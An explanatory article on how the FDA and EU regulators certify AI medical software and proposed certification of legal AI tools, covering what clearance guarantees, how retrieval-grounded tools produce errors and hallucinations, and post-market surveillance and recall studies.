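# Government certification of AI tools for medicine, law and the courts, and what clearance can guarantee

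## What does a government certify when it certifies an AI tool?

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product met stated requirements. Governments rely on it for goods whose faults buyers cannot easily see, such as electrical equipment, radio transmitters and medical devices. The rules for medical devices also cover much medical software. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which devices may go on sale. It usually permits a sale through clearance, which means it found the device substantially equivalent to one already lawfully sold. In the European Union, the maker of a riskier device needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation designated by an EU state to assess products. Lawyers, scholars and court bodies have proposed comparable certificates for AI tools used in legal practice and in courts. Many AI tools in medicine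 and law now work the same way. A search program finds passages in a collection of documents, and a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more, uses them to write an answer.

### Who certifies what

On a seller's website the word "certified" can stand for several different acts, with different issuers.

| Act | What it covers | Who issues it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
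| Permission before sale | A product | A government regulator | FDA clearance of a device |
| Certification by an outside body | A product, or the way a company manages part of its work | An organisation independent of the maker | A notified body's certificate |
| Declaration of conformity | A product | Its maker | A signed statement that a device meets a standard |
| Accreditation | An organisation that tests or certifies | An accreditation body | A finding that a laboratory is competent to run certain tests |
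| Licence to practise | A person | A state authority, such as a medical board or a state's highest court | A doctor's or lawyer's licence |

Definitions of "certification" vary. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards organisations, reserves the word for statements by a third party, someone who is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product. It counts regulators that protect consumers among the parties with a user's interest, and has no term for formal statements by those parties. Americans use the word more loosely. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes federal, state and local governments among those who run certification programmes, for things as varied as meat and amusement rides. The looser sense suits AI tools better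 because it covers both a regulator's clearance and a private body's certificate.

A maker's declaration can rest on tests by an outside laboratory, but the maker alone makes the statement. According to Carnahan and Phelps, authorities generally accept declarations where a faulty product would do little harm, where penalties are adequate, or where someone can pull the product from the market. For higher stakes they want an independent decision, and often the government approves a certifier, which then vouches for the product. The US workplace safety agency, for instance, requires certain products to meet safety requirements, but it recognises and audits private laboratories that do the testing and certifying. The EU's device rules work similarly, through certifiers called notified bodies. A 2025 text published by the Council of the EU counted 51 of them designated under the main device regulation.

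Certificates for management systems are especially confusing. A software company may be certified under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. This means an auditor has examined how the company protects information, but the auditor may never have tested its product on medical or legal questions.

The state examines a person once before granting a professional licence, which then covers a wide range of work, including problems no examiner foresaw. The state can allow that breadth because the holder owes duties to patients or clients and can lose the licence for breaching them. Software owes no duties, so a certifier has to limit a product certificate to a much narrower range of uses.

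### The four limits of a certificate

A product certificate, whoever issues it, shows only that a specific version, used for a specific purpose, met the requirements on the evidence considered, as of a specific date. The paperwork reflects all four limits. Under the EU's medical device regulation (2017), a notified body's certificate must state its dates of issue and expiry, identify the device unambiguously, and record the examinations and tests performed. American documents are just as narrow. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, a program that manages medication for adults with type 2 diabetes, gives the product's name with what looks like a version code, "01-00-US". In its letter of 23 December 2025, the FDA (2025) found the program substantially equivalent only for the indications for use enclosed with the letter.

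A hypothetical example shows why each limit matters. On 1 March, a regulator certifies version 2.1 of a tool that answers hospital pharmacists' questions about adult drug doses. The regulator relies on a test in which the tool answered 480 of 500 questions correctly.

In April the maker swaps in a newer language model and ships version 2.2. Version 2.1 gave the 480 correct answers, and nobody yet knows how 2.2 would score. A newer model doesn't guarantee a better product. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) found that one standard way of adding retrieved documents raised a small model's accuracy on medical questions and lowered a stronger model's. They advise testing again whenever the model, the search component, the document collection or the intended use changes. The model can also change without the maker's knowledge. FDA's *Total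 Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper and not a statement of policy, points out that a product may send its queries to a model that is not itself a medical device, and that such products often rely on models meant to change rapidly. Most of these are foundation models, large general-purpose models on which other companies build. If the company that runs one replaces it, the tool is no longer the one that was certified.

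The hospital could also keep version 2.1 but change its use by putting it on the public website, where parents ask about doses for their children. None of the 500 questions concerned a child, and a parent may miss a mistake that a pharmacist would have caught. This kind of change happens easily with language models because they answer almost any question. The FDA acknowledges in its paper that it may struggle to judge a product's risk, and so to choose the rules for it, if the intended use is not well defined.

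The third limit is the evidence. Suppose a reviewer finds that 300 of the 500 questions dealt with the same ten drugs. The score is still 480 out of 500, but it is weak evidence of how the tool handles the hundreds of other drugs a hospital stocks. Carnahan and Phelps similarly note that a coffee pot standard that covers only the cord gives no assurance about the heating element.

A certificate's findings can become outdated even if the tool doesn't change. If the national drug guide lowers the maximum dose of a heart medicine in June, an answer that the examiners marked correct in March is now dangerous. Updating the tool's copy of the guide would alter the certified product, but leaving it alone would make the answers outdated. Regulators can partly address this problem. UpDoc's maker, for example, asked the FDA for a predetermined change control plan, a list of later changes that the agency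 authorises together with the device. Certifiers can also repeat their checks while a product is on sale, let a certificate expire, suspend it or withdraw it.

None of these changes proves that the tool has got worse. Version 2.2 might score 495, but a buyer can no longer infer that from the certificate and needs another reason to trust the tool. Even when the certificate is unexpired and the product unchanged, the assurance it gives does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees, according to the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

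### From question to cited answer

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, and its training data ends at some date. Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare*, give the example of a patient who asks about a COVID-19 variant that spread after the model's training. A retrieval-grounded tool first searches for relevant documents, then gives them to the model with the question, a method engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools, compare the method to an open-book exam.

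Two questions illustrate the process. A lawyer asks what test US federal courts apply to a state law that restricts abortion. From 1992 they applied the "undue burden" test of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. In 2022 the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and courts now apply rational basis review, which is far easier for a state to satisfy. A patient asks how much ibuprofen is safe to take at one time. The final errors described below are documented, because researchers found real tools giving bad answers on both subjects. The stages before those errors are illustrations of what can go wrong.

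The tool searches a collection of documents called the corpus. For the lawyer, it holds statutes and judgments, including *Casey* and a long line of later opinions that apply it. For the patient, it might hold drug leaflets, clinical guidelines and journal articles. The document that settles a question may be missing or out of date, or the corpus may contain material that does not belong there. When the answer is missing, the tool should decline to answer, but Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* that it may answer anyway if the question is close to what the corpus covers. Kim and colleagues found that one system, when asked whether poison ivy is contagious, retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the model used them in its answer.

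The next step is to build the index. Software cuts each document into short passages, or chunks, and a second model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. A cut in the wrong place can cause errors later, when the system searches the index. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) asked a test system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The chunk with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search missed it. Similarly, the sentence of *Dobbs* that states the new test could be in a chunk that never mentions abortion, and a leaflet's dose could be in one chunk and its warning for people with kidney disease in the next.

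The tool also converts the question into numbers and retrieves the chunks whose numbers are closest. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, it retrieved sixteen. Closeness measures similarity of meaning, which is a poor guide to legal authority. As Magesh and colleagues explain, the applicable rule depends on the jurisdiction and the period, and two passages can sound alike when only one is still law. Thirty years of opinions about undue burdens closely match the lawyer's question, whether or not they are still law. Similarly, many studies mention ibuprofen and a dose without assessing whether the dose is safe. Some tools have the model rewrite the question before the search, which helps on average but can base the search on a wrong guess. In one child's case that Kim and colleagues describe, the model's first reasoning favoured parvovirus, and the search returned material on parvovirus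 but nothing on ehrlichiosis, the infection the child had.

Another model then ranks the fetched chunks again, and the tool keeps only those at the top. Leung and colleagues asked their system which of two convicted defendants had the longer sentence. The search had found both terms, but the chunk with the eight-year term fell below the cut-off, and the system named the defendant who got four years. In the patient's case, the tool might drop the chunk about kidneys.

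In the generation step, the language model writes the answer from the question and the surviving chunks. It can add things that no chunk contains. Leung and colleagues' system, for example, used one set of hospital records to produce a history of Parkinson's disease for a man who had been generally healthy. The model can also merge facts about two people or make arithmetic errors. It can follow its training instead of the retrieved documents, which is a particular danger in law, where it may have been trained on far more text about a general rule than about the exception that governs the case. The error on the ibuprofen question arose at about this step. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose. That figure matched the dose in a study of how the body absorbs and clears the drug, but the study had not examined the safety of different doses.

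Last, the tool attaches citations. The model may cite a chunk unrelated to the sentence, or produce a reference that matches none of the retrieved chunks. Kim and colleagues could not confirm that some of these unmatched references existed. The ibuprofen answer cited the absorption study, which is real. On abortion, Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, gave the undue burden test as current law and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That case is also real, and no court has overturned it, but the answer relied on its description of *Casey*, so a lawyer who followed the link would have found an opinion that seemed to confirm the mistake.

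Errors at an early step tend to cause others at later steps, so one can seldom tell from the final answer where the problem began. Leung and colleagues distinguish sixteen types of error even after setting aside faults in the corpus.

### Hallucination and groundedness

Groundedness is whether the cited source supports the statement attached to it. A hallucination is an answer that contains false information or falsely claims that a source supports it. Both definitions follow Magesh and colleagues, who check whether an answer is correct and, if it is, whether its sources support it. They call a correct answer misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support it or does not apply, and ungrounded if its key statements have no citation. They count misgrounded answers as hallucinations but ungrounded ones as incomplete, because an ungrounded answer asserts nothing false.

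An AI tool's answer can be true but unsupported by the source it cites, or supported but false. Suppose a tool gives the patient the answer "Do not take ibuprofen together with naproxen", with a link to a study of how food slows the absorption of ibuprofen. The advice is sound, since the two drugs are of the same type and together raise the risk of stomach bleeding, but the study never mentions naproxen. Now suppose a tool gives the lawyer the answer "A state may not place an undue burden on a woman's right to an abortion", with a link to *Casey*. The Court did hold that in *Casey*, but the answer has been false as a statement of current law since 2022.

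Professions also differ on what makes an answer grounded. Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it sticks to the documents supplied, even if those documents are irrelevant or inaccurate. The *Casey* answer meets that definition but not the one used by Magesh and colleagues, which requires support from the law that governs the question.

Sellers and regulators use still other definitions of hallucination. One executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw, appeared to use the word only for made-up cases, statutes and regulations. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which Magesh and colleagues think can be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. By their own definition, each of the three commercial tools they tested hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of answers. The FDA discussion paper defines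 hallucination as the generation of erroneous or false content in response to a user's prompt. The naproxen answer arguably doesn't meet that definition, since every word of the advice is true. A certifier that required a tool to be "free of hallucinations" would have to choose one of these definitions before anyone could test for it.

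## What must medical software show before it is cleared?

A maker has to show the FDA evidence for its software only if the software is a medical device. US law defines devices by purpose, so software counts if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The FDA explained in its 2024 discussion paper that it judges intent from what the maker says about a product, how the maker designed it and how it reaches users. A program that tells a patient which treatment to take is therefore a device, while a training aid for doctors that uses the same language model probably is not.

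An open-ended model can make a product's intended use unclear. The FDA illustrates this with an app in which people enter an herb and a drug and learn whether the literature mentions an interaction. The agency considers such apps low-risk and generally doesn't enforce the device rules against them, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. But if a generative model wrote the answers, the app might also recommend a different herb or drug, which would be a new medical function that the maker never declared.

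### The exclusion for decision support

Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to training slides from the FDA, the Act excludes software for running a health facility's administration and for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, among other things. The exclusion that matters most for AI tools covers some clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals decide about patients. Such software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

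- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements of the body.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records, published studies or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
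- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions, though the guidance does not bind the agency or anyone else. A program that looks for fractures on an X-ray is a device, but one that works from the radiologist's written report may not be. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. A tool that gives treatment recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, even if a tool that gives doctors the same recommendations is not.

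The condition about independent review is meant to guard against automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The FDA considers this bias worse in emergencies, when a doctor has little time to look at anything else, so it treats software for urgent decisions as a device. For other software, it recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, explain in plain language how the program reaches its recommendations, describe the data and studies behind it, and warn users about missing or unexpected inputs.

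The maker decides for itself whether its product meets the conditions. It can ask for the FDA's opinion but does not have to, and if it concludes that the product is not a device, it files nothing.

### The January 2026 revision

The FDA loosened its reading of the conditions in guidance issued on 6 January 2026, which it replaced with another version on 29 January. Under its 2022 guidance, software counted as a device if it gave a doctor one answer instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. The agency now does not intend to regulate single-answer software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a program that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A program that used the same data to predict a heart attack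 or similar event within 24 hours would still need FDA review.

It is hard to tell which software the FDA will now review. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency does not explain how far ahead a prediction must look to avoid review. According to an article in the National Law Review, it also does not explain how it will judge that only one option is appropriate. The agency chose not to enforce the rules against single-answer software, but it did not declare that such software meets the legal conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger note that it can reverse that decision.

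Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) calls the FDA's actions the week of the revision a significant shift, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the FDA was imposing conditions with no basis in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the agency had often been too cautious about low-risk software, but ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of safety, since a risk score or likely diagnosis can harm patients if nobody has properly validated it. The FDA didn't seek public comment before issuing the revision.

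The agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January. Its decision-support guidance of 29 January still refers readers to a document on the international regulators' forum website that has the same title as the withdrawn guidance.

### Answer tools for doctors

Hundreds of thousands of US doctors use retrieval-grounded tools from companies such as OpenEvidence, Doximity and UpToDate, and the FDA does not review or regulate these tools (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*).

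The case for leaving these tools out of the device rules follows the statute closely. They work mainly from text and cite their sources, and their makers aim them at professionals. OpenEvidence requires users of its app to have a National Provider Identifier, the number that US health professionals use for billing, and promises that every answer is cited and grounded in peer-reviewed literature. The FDA lists programs that match a patient's information to peer-reviewed publications among its examples of software that can fall outside the device rules. Makers also put the doctor's responsibility in writing. In EBSCO's *Terms of Use for DynaMed, DynaMedex, Dynamic Health, DynaMed Decisions*, which also cover its Dyna AI, users agree to rely on their own judgment. EBSCO also states in the terms that licensed professionals have reviewed the site's information, except for output generated for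 the user.

That case is weaker for a tool with an open text box. A doctor can enter a patient's symptoms into OpenEvidence and ask what might explain them, the Miami Herald reported. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that the status of such products remains unclear, because nothing stops a user from asking about one patient and getting one specific diagnosis. General chatbots raise the same difficulty. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that two popular models readily acted like decision-support devices across a range of scenarios when prompted to.

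Citations can also make independent review look easier than it is. The doctor has to open the links and check that the sources support the answer, because a misgrounded answer, like the one about ibuprofen, can cite a real study. These makers would also have difficulty providing the disclosures the FDA recommends. The agency asks for a description of the data behind the software's recommendation, but it acknowledged in 2024 that companies building on someone else's foundation model may struggle to find out what went into it.

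The FDA has not settled the question. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for comments and changes no policy. The paper proposes judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the harm a wrong output could cause. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this doesn't help developers work out whether a product is a device in the first place. The firm's lawyers expect that formal policy could take months or years. Patients, providers and companies had already sent hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

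Outsiders mostly have to test these tools with whatever access the makers allow. Researchers at NYU Langone Health had to type hundreds of questions into clinical tools by hand, Palmer reports, because the companies typically offered no automated access. The Cures Act requires a government report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded kinds of software, according to the FDA, but the report surveys whole categories and doesn't test individual products.

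### The three American routes

Once software counts as a device, its class determines most of what the maker must show. The FDA assigns each device to Class I, II or III, with higher classes for devices that need more controls to keep them safe. It generally lets the lowest-risk devices go on sale without review. The others take one of three routes to market.

| Route | When it applies | What the FDA must decide | Usual evidence for AI software |
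|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Low to moderate risk, with a predicate | Is the device substantially equivalent to the predicate? | A comparison with the predicate, software tests and accuracy on stored cases |
| De Novo request | Low to moderate risk, with no predicate | Can controls for this new type of device give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness? | Performance tests, often with a clinical study |
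| Premarket approval | High risk | Is there reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective? | Clinical studies and a review of manufacturing |

The 510(k) route is named after a section of the device law. The maker compares the new device to an earlier one, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have come through the 510(k) route or through De Novo, or it may have been on sale before the modern device law took effect in May 1976.

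Under the statute, a "substantially equivalent" device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs in a way that matters, the maker must also show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference does not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA can ask for clinical data to settle this, but for many devices it accepts laboratory or software tests.

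A finding of substantial equivalence is therefore a comparison between the new device and its predicate. The FDA does not find that the new device improves patients' health, or that it beats the alternatives a hospital might buy. It usually reviews what the maker sends rather than testing the device itself, and its regulations forbid makers to present clearance as official approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court endorsed a lower court's remark that the process "is focused on equivalence, not safety". That case concerned a pacemaker part that went on sale in 1982, before Congress wrote the present comparison of safety and effectiveness into the law in 1990. The FDA holds that those principles underlie all its reviews. Even so, a device can be as safe and effective as its predicate and still be unsafe or ineffective, if the predicate is.

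Repeated comparisons can also let performance decline gradually. Suppose a predicate finds 90 of every 100 strokes, and reviewers decide that a new device that finds 88 is close enough. A third device, compared only with the second, might find 86. Each drop is small, but the third device misses 14 strokes in every 100, compared with 10 for the original. Setting a minimum score for the whole type of device, or comparing each new device with the original, would prevent this.

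When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new category of device and usually sets special controls, which are testing and labelling requirements that every later device in the category must meet. Later devices can use the first one as a predicate.

### A chain of predicates

One chain started with ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that looks for a blocked large artery on brain scans. If it detects a possible blockage, it messages a specialist's phone while the radiologist reviews the scan as usual. No suitable predicate existed, so Viz.ai used the De Novo route, and the FDA granted its request in February 2018. The company's evidence included a retrospective study (one using existing records) in which it compared the program's results on 300 scans with those of two neuroradiologists. The FDA created a category for software that sorts scans by urgency and notifies a specialist.

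In August 2018 the FDA cleared Aidoc's BriefCase, with ContaCT as its predicate. BriefCase looked for bleeding inside the skull, while ContaCT looked for a blocked artery. These emergencies call for different treatment, and an algorithm trained to find one would not necessarily find the other. The intended uses matched at a more general level, because both programs flag suspicious scans so that someone looks at them sooner. Aidoc then extended BriefCase to other conditions, including blood clots in the lungs, using its own earlier clearance as the predicate.

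Within two years, the chain had gone from software for blocked brain arteries to software for clots in the lungs. The later products were not necessarily poor. Aidoc tested each on scans showing the relevant condition, and the special controls for this category require performance tests that include enough cases from important groups of patients. But a buyer can learn almost nothing from ContaCT's results about how well BriefCase finds a lung clot, and has to look at BriefCase's own test for that condition.

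### What the public summaries report

The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2025) described an audit by Siontis and colleagues of all 903 products on the FDA's list of AI devices as of August 2024. The 510(k) route accounted for 877 of them and De Novo for 22, which leaves four for premarket approval. Nearly three quarters were software alone, and the rest were physical devices containing AI.

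The researchers found a clinical performance study reported in the summaries of 505 devices, or 56%. Another 24% of summaries stated that the maker had conducted no such study, and the rest left it unclear whether one had been done. Among the 505 devices, only 8% had a prospective study, which collects data after the study begins, and 2% had a randomised trial. Only 29% gave results by sex and 23% by age group.

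An audit of older devices had similar results. Lin and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) examined the summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. They could not find the study design in 47% of the summaries, and 95.5% lacked patient demographics. About 8% reported prospective data. The two audits' samples overlap heavily, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

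Both audits measure what the public can read, which may be less than what the FDA saw. Makers write the public summaries for 510(k) devices themselves, and they may leave out results by age or sex that they submitted to the FDA. Some programs also need less clinical evidence. One that sharpens an image may need only technical tests, unlike one that detects cancer. A hospital deciding whether to buy a cancer-detection program cannot use data that stayed in the FDA's files, so if the summary does not describe the patients in the test, the hospital can't tell whether they resembled its own.

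The list has grown quickly since those audits and had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The yearly counts in The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* rise from 80 in 2019 to 335 in 2025, and radiology accounts for 1,230 of the devices. FDA has therefore mostly cleared software that reads images, where testers can compare each output with an expert's reading of the same scan, and has little experience with tools that write open-ended answers. In a 2025 version of its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, FDA encouraged makers to put more information in their summaries so that a later update could identify devices that use large language models.

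The FDA has not loosened every requirement. In spring 2026 it rejected a petition from the radiology software maker Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review, according to the April issue of Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026).

### The European route

The EU's medical device regulation also defines devices by intended purpose, and its definition names software, prediction and prognosis. It has no equivalent of the American exclusion for decision support that a doctor can check. Guidance from the EU's coordination group of national regulators does not count software as a device if it only stores data, transmits it or runs simple searches. But software that processes information for the medical benefit of individual patients can be a device even if only doctors use it.

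Devices fall into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Under a special rule for software, any program that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put a patient in immediate danger. All other software is class I.

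The same function can therefore face very different requirements in Europe and the United States. European regulators use a program that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor to consider as an example of a class IIa device. The FDA lists a similar program among those that are not devices, provided the doctor can see the studies behind the ranking.

The maker of ordinary class I software carries out its own conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a notified body, which audits its quality management system and examines its technical files. The notified body may check the files for only a sample of the maker's devices in class IIa and most of class IIb, but it examines the file for every class III device. It can then issue a certificate for up to five years.

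The file must include a clinical evaluation, which is a planned and continuing review of clinical data about the device. For software, European regulators require the maker to show that the program's output has an accepted link to the medical condition, that the program processes its input correctly and reliably, and that the output gives clinically useful results in the intended patients. For example, a program that estimates the risk of kidney failure from a blood test needs evidence that the test relates to kidney failure, that the calculation is accurate, and that the estimate is valid for the patients doctors will use it on.

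A maker may draw on published studies, its own trials or data from an equivalent device. Equivalence has a narrower role than in the United States. It lets the maker use the other device's clinical data, but the new device must still be judged on whether it is safe and performs as intended. The maker must also have enough access to that data to justify the claim of equivalence, which is difficult if a competitor owns it. On paper, the European test is more direct than the 510(k) comparison. Outsiders cannot easily check whether notified bodies apply it more strictly, because makers must publish a summary of their clinical evidence only for implants and class III devices. MyBusinessFuture, a business website, found no European list comparable to the FDA's. In May 2026, the EU began requiring companies to use the first parts of EUDAMED, its device database.

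At least one maker of a retrieval-grounded tool for doctors, Prof. Valmed, has obtained European certification. OpenEvidence instead withdrew from the UK and EU; Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* dates reports of this to late April 2026. In a notice reproduced in WWWhatsnew's *OpenEvidence* (2026), the company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty" and named the EU's AI Act, a general law on AI, among the causes. An AI device that needs a notified body under the device rules also counts as high-risk under that Act, which adds requirements on areas such as data quality and human oversight. The two laws overlap in many places, as *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (2026) discusses.

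### Proposals to revise the European rules

The European Commission wants to reduce that overlap. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone some duties under the AI Act until the technical standards for meeting them are ready. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, explains that the package would also make it easier for notified bodies to check a product against the device rules and the AI Act in a single process.

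In a second proposal, from December 2025, the Commission would amend the device regulation itself. It would move some software to lower risk classes and replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would no longer apply directly to makers of medical devices. Some AI software moved to a lower class might no longer need a notified body, in which case no one outside the company would have to examine the evidence before sale.

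By June 2026 negotiators had reached a provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus, according to the June issue of Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026). The revision of the device regulation was still under discussion.

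## What happens after a medical tool is cleared?

Makers often test medical software on a few hundred or a few thousand cases, and hospitals may then use it on millions. Post-market surveillance, which tracks a product's problems and performance after it goes on sale, should catch faults that earlier tests missed. American law relies mainly on reports of individual accidents, while European law also requires makers to look for problems before anyone complains.

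### Reports, studies and recalls in the United States

A maker must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Makers must also keep a file of complaints and check whether each one requires a report.

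The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out narrower duties for hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics. If they suspect that a device was involved in a death, they must report it to both the FDA and the maker within ten working days. If they suspect that a device was involved in a serious injury, they must report it to the maker within the same period. They do not have to report malfunctions. Doctors' offices do not have to report anything, although doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

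The FDA receives more than two million reports a year and has long published them in a database called MAUDE. In March 2026 it announced a new platform that was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May and to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. Faster publication does not make the reports more complete. The agency warns in *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* that these reports alone can't be used to determine how common a problem is, because many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and nobody records how often people use each device. Ten reports might be alarming for a program that has read 10,000 scans but not for one that has read ten million.

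The FDA can also order a study, and for high-risk devices it can make one a condition of premarket approval. For other devices, including many that came through the 510(k) route, it can order one after clearance if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Agency staff first need some reason to single out the device.

A recall is the correction or removal of a device that does not comply with the law. As RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* points out, users do not always have to stop using the device or return it, and for software the correction is often an update. Makers start most recalls, but the FDA can order one if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm. Makers must notify the agency if they correct or remove a device to reduce a risk to health.

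### Surveillance in the European Union

The EU's medical device regulation requires every maker to have a surveillance plan for gathering and analysing complaints, published studies and information about similar devices. For a class I device, the maker writes a report and updates it when necessary. For class IIa, it must write a periodic safety report at least every two years, and for classes IIb and III at least once a year. These periodic reports must include sales volume, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where feasible, how often they use it. Reviewers can therefore estimate how common a problem is, which they cannot do from the American reports alone.

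Makers must also carry out clinical follow-up, collecting new data from patients once the device is in use, or justify not doing so. A maker of software that predicts kidney failure might compare the predictions with what happened to patients over the next two years. That could reveal errors that no doctor had noticed.

European makers have to report serious incidents too, usually within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. The regulation covers harm that a device causes indirectly, so a wrong output that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment can count. Makers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk.

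Each of these duties depends on someone noticing a problem:

| Duty | Who has to notice | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report, US or EU | A doctor, patient or hospital worker who connects the harm with the device | Errors that look like ordinary illness or bad luck |
| Study ordered by the FDA | Agency staff | Faults that nobody suspects |
| EU periodic report | The maker's staff, from complaints, sales data and published studies | Faults that leave no trace in those records |
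| EU clinical follow-up | Researchers who compare the device's output with patients' outcomes | Rare faults, and faults in patients outside the study |
| Recall | Usually the maker, sometimes the FDA | Faults that neither has learned of |

### What the recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these. Makers began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Well over half of the recalls were still open when the study ended.

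After adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, Lee and colleagues also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no clinical validation reported in their public summaries (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The researchers suggest that investors may push those companies to launch products too early, but they couldn't test that explanation with their data.

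A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between missing evidence and recalls. It followed the 903 devices from the larger audit of public summaries described in the previous section. Makers had recalled 43 of them by August 2024, after a median of 458 days. They had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose summaries left the matter unclear. But after adjusting for other features of the devices, the researchers estimated that devices with unclear evidence had a recall rate only 39% higher, with a 95% interval from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase.

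The type of product may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 12.1% of physical devices containing AI but 2.1% of products that were software alone. They adjusted for product type, while Lee and colleagues did not. Neither paper shows that skipping a clinical study causes recalls, since a company that skips one may be careless in other ways.

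The low recall rate for software is hard to interpret because the programs may be safer, or their faults may be harder to see than a broken part. A maker can also fix a program with an update that it does not label a recall, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their count omits such updates. Lin and colleagues' audit of 691 devices, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that AI devices had lower rates of both recalls and adverse events than other 510(k) devices, but the same uncertainty applies to that comparison.

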